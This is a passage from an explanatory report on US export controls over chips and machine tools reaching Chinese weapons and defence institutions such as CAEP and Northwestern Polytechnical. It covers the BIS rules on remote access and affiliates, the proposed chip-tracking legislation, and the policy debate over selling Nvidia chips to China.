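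McCaul published the results on 7 December 2023. In its announcement, *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused BIS of often putting business ahead of national security and approving virtually all licences for controlled technology to China. The report mentions CAEP in only one sentence, in a list of failures. Citing the Journal, it blames BIS for not stopping the state institute from importing Intel and Nvidia chips "from the United States". The Journal had reported purchases from resellers in China, which would have been much harder for BIS to stop.

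Most of the recommendations would have made little difference to CAEP. McCaul wanted BIS to refuse all licences for national-security-controlled goods to China and to define a presumption of denial as refusal in essentially every case. These changes matter only when someone applies for a licence, and the Journal describes no application by CAEP's suppliers. He also proposed that a listing should cover a company's whole corporate network, or at least the subsidiaries in which it owns half or more. That could help against trading companies that CAEP owns, but not independent dealers. His call for a standard that is easier to prove than willfulness in criminal cases is more relevant, though prosecutors would still have to get a Chinese dealer into an American court.

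No penalty or prosecution over the CAEP purchases appears to be public, and the committee's report mentions none. Its main example of enforcement is the $300 million penalty that BIS imposed in April 2023 on Seagate, an American company that had sold Huawei more than $1 billion of hard drives. Seagate had said in September 2020 that it was still supplying Huawei and did not think it needed a licence. BIS relied on a foreign-direct-product rule that applied to Huawei through a footnote in Huawei's Entity List entry. The case took about two and a half years, even though Seagate was American and had disclosed that it was supplying Huawei.

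## Later procurement findings and rule changes, 2024 to 2026

By early November 2023, a month before McCaul published his report, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had examined CAEP's own paperwork in much greater depth. Its year-long investigation, *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China's nuclear program*, covered more than 900 bidding and contract documents that CAEP had disclosed since 2022. The reporters focused on machine tools, the computer-controlled machines that cut metal parts, and found the names of dozens of Western companies and products.

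*Table.Briefing*, a German newsletter from Table.Media that covered the investigation, said the clearest evidence came from a recruitment video. In the video, a young CAEP technician works with a five-axis milling machine from the German-Japanese manufacturer DMG Mori. Such a machine can move the cutter or the workpiece in three directions and also tilt it, so it can make precisely curved parts in one operation. DMG Mori confirmed that it made the machine, but said it had not supplied it directly and couldn't identify the model. The company has developed sensors that shut a machine down if someone dismantles it to move it, and only a service technician can then restart it. It did not say whether this machine had such a sensor.

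The evidence on two German companies is weaker. CAEP's documents indicate that it bought machines from a Chinese manufacturer, Guangdong Jinke, which Nikkei linked to components and software from Heidenhain. Heidenhain said it had found no breach of export rules and could not follow every step of a complex supply chain. CAEP named a machine from OPS-Ingersoll as a product it wanted, but nothing shows that it got one. Nikkei judged that the trades appeared legal for the Western companies, a position similar to that of Intel and Nvidia.

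According to IndraStra Global's *Japan Includes Chinese Nuclear Lab in WMD Concern List* (2023), Japan added CAEP to its End User List on 6 December 2023. The United States had listed it more than 26 years earlier. The Nikkei findings may have prompted Japan's decision, but the economy ministry revises the list about once a year anyway. Japanese exporters need approval to supply a listed organisation unless the goods clearly won't be used for weapons of mass destruction, according to Daily Mirror's *Japan adds Chinese nuclear weapons lab and others to WMD concern list*. The American list is stricter because it has no exception for harmless uses.

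Nikkei investigated machine tools, so its findings do not show whether CAEP kept buying American chips after 2022. The more recent evidence on chips concerns other Chinese institutions on the Entity List.

### Chips at a university and a supercomputing centre

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2001 and tightened the restrictions in 2019. In *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that the university had bought two Nvidia H200 data-centre chips in October 2026 and rented the use of others. Two days later, Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) described an award at one of the supercomputing centres that BIS had listed in 2021.

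| Buyer and date of record (2026) | Nvidia products | Price in yuan | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, January | Eight H200s | 441,700 | Seven-month rental |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, January | Eight H200s | 441,000 | Seven-month rental |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, April | At least 24 A100s | 375,000 | Rental |
| Jinan centre, June | RTX 5090 cards and DGX Spark computers, number not stated | 148,500 | Purchase |
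| Northwestern Polytechnical, October | Two H200s | 874,700 | Purchase |

The university also rented servers with eight A100s and eight A800s, the A800 being a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China.

The H200 is far more powerful than any chip the Journal found at CAEP. Under the formula in the October 2022 rule, it scores about 15,800, more than three times the licence threshold, while CAEP's V100s scored less than half the threshold. Northwestern Polytechnical therefore obtained a chip that the United States controls by type as well as by customer.

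The cases are more similar in quantity. Two H200s have roughly twice the double-precision capacity of the four V100s in CAEP's 2020 tender, but that is still tiny compared with a supercomputer's capacity. The April rental is the closest match to CAEP's work because the university wanted it for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. The 24 A100s have more than seven times the double-precision capacity of the four V100s.

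The purchasing route has hardly changed since 2020. The university's management school bought its H200s from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a supplier whose contact details Reuters couldn't find. Other little-known Chinese companies won the rental contracts. Like CAEP, the buyer published the deal under its own name.

Baptista found little in the records about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were. The two H200s could have been smuggled into China or imported under a licence for another customer. Licensed sales are a less likely explanation for the January rentals, because Washington only began allowing some H200 exports to China that month. Those chips were probably either outside China or already there without a licence. Where Nvidia's contractors made the chips matters less than it did for the V100s, because a foreign-direct-product rule now covers advanced computing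 chips made abroad.

A management school is also unlikely to do missile research, so the purchase is poor evidence of military use, though this doesn't affect the licence requirement. The cybersecurity school's January contracts covered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of training AI models, but it is unclear from the records what the models were for.

The Jinan award notice is vaguer still, giving the quantity as "one batch" and listing the card only as "RTX5090". Nvidia sells a standard RTX 5090, which needs a licence for any buyer in China, and modified versions for the Chinese market called the 5090 D and 5090 D v2. Radio Free Asia could not tell which the centre had ordered. The DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, is sold openly in China, so, as with CAEP's gaming cards, the seller's problem is who the buyer is rather than what was sold. The batch was worth about $22,000,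 so at American launch prices of about $2,000 for the card and $4,000 for the computer, it can't have held more than about ten items.

As with the CAEP records, none of these proves delivery, though Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner. Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records and found restricted Nvidia chips, or computing services that used them, at other institutions, including four A800s at Beihang University, which has close ties to the defence industry. The records are enough to show that a market exists, but not to measure its size.

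### Why renting is harder to police

A company that rents out computing power keeps the chip in its own server room, whereas a resale to CAEP transfers the chip to a new end user. The renting customer sends programs and data over a network and receives the results. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that "physical export controls" don't apply to such access, as Tang reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House passed his bill to extend the controls to remote access, but it had not become law by mid-November 2026.

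A Chinese company might have bought A100s lawfully in 2021, before the United States restricted them by type, and might now rent time on them to a listed university. An inspector visiting the company would find every chip in its recorded location. The provider's account records are the evidence of who used the chips, and a seven-month contract can end before anyone asks to see them. Renting is also cheap, since each of the January contracts, for eight H200s, cost about as much as the management school paid for a single H200.

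CAEP would presumably not want to put a warhead code on a commercial company's server, so renting computing power suits work like the search for damaged laser glass better than secret simulations. Renting is also easier for the authorities to stop, since a provider can cut off a customer at once, while nobody can recall a chip that a dealer has delivered.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed part of the problem with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already provide this much computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting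 GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million for one data centre or a group of linked ones.

That is equivalent to about 760 H200s. If a Malaysian data centre's only Chinese customer were Northwestern Polytechnical, renting the university all 16 H200s in the January contracts would reach about 2 per cent of the threshold. BIS designed the rule to stop Chinese companies from training large AI models abroad, and the threshold makes sense for that purpose, but the rule will do little about a laboratory that needs one or two servers. It also would not have affected the 2020 to 2022 purchases, because CAEP was buying its own hardware.

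### Affiliates, H200 licences and chip tracking

The affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, also bears on purchases like CAEP's. It extends the restrictions on a listed organisation to any company in which listed organisations own half or more, as McCaul had recommended in 2023. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension with the US-China trade truce, so the rule's future probably depends on diplomacy as much as on its merits.

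The known tenders were in CAEP's own name, so the affiliates rule would have stopped a purchase only if CAEP secretly owned the winning bidder or bought through another company it owned that BIS had not listed.

Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to export H200s and less powerful chips to China case by case. The policy was still in place when Baptista wrote in November. Exporters must have safeguards to keep listed organisations and military users from accessing the chips remotely, and the separate restrictions on Northwestern Polytechnical and other listed buyers still apply. The policy loosens the rules for ordinary customers. It would not have stopped CAEP's purchases, because the performance of the chips the Journal identified did not make a licence necessary. The remote-access condition is more relevant to the rentals at Northwestern Polytechnical, but only if the rented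 chips entered China under the policy.

Chip tracking is still a proposal. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. It could choose among several kinds, including location signals and periodic audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company could move incriminating chips before an audit. The objection is sound unless the department conducts audits at random times or gives very short notice.

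A computer at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several such measurements can reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

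Even a perfect location-verification system would have done little about CAEP's purchases. The bill covers advanced AI chips, which excludes the GeForce cards and very probably the V100. Those products were already in China lawfully, so a signal from China would have raised no alarm. To detect the resale, the system would have had to distinguish a laboratory in Mianyang from an ordinary customer in Chengdu, about 110 kilometres away, and a one-millisecond difference in reply time is enough to make that impossible. An audit could have revealed that a chip was missing from its approved address, but gaming cards sold through shops have no approved address to audit.

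In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for tighter chip restrictions in the bill on 3 December. The measures were not yet law at that point.

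### The dispute over selling to China

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, had argued that continued sales would preserve American technological leadership and keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. The argument has some force because a laboratory that has written its programs for Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite them to switch to Huawei's, which gives it a reason to stay. Once it has rewritten them, it has less reason to come back.

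Nvidia has also said that the controls have effectively shut it out of China's market for AI data centres. *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, contrasts this with a Reuters review that found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips. Both can be true, because a manufacturer can lose direct sales while resellers and rental companies keep supplying its products. But if so, the controls have not pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic chips as completely as Nvidia's complaint suggests.

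The same report describes the opposing case from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. In its annual report of 18 November 2026, the commission said that China's military was seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons, command systems and logistics, and that chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon still trailed Nvidia's. Gregory Allen, the former Defense Department official who had commented on the CAEP purchases in 2023, made a similar argument in an interview for *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026), warning that advanced American chips reaching China could threaten American military superiority.

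The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different periods. If Chinese chips are worse today, each H200 that reaches China's military gives it something it can't easily get at home, which supports the commission's position. Huang was concerned about what Chinese companies will be able to make after several more years in a protected market. Comparing current chips, as the commission did, doesn't resolve that concern, but Huang's argument leaves out the military use of chips sold in the meantime.

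More licensed sales would also make more H200s available to the resellers and rental companies that serve listed institutions. Supporters of sales can reply that Northwestern Polytechnical was already renting H200s in the month the policy began, so refusing licences hadn't kept the chips away from it. That argument is fair for a customer that wants 16 chips but much less persuasive for one that wants tens of thousands, because an order of that size is far harder to fill through small dealers.
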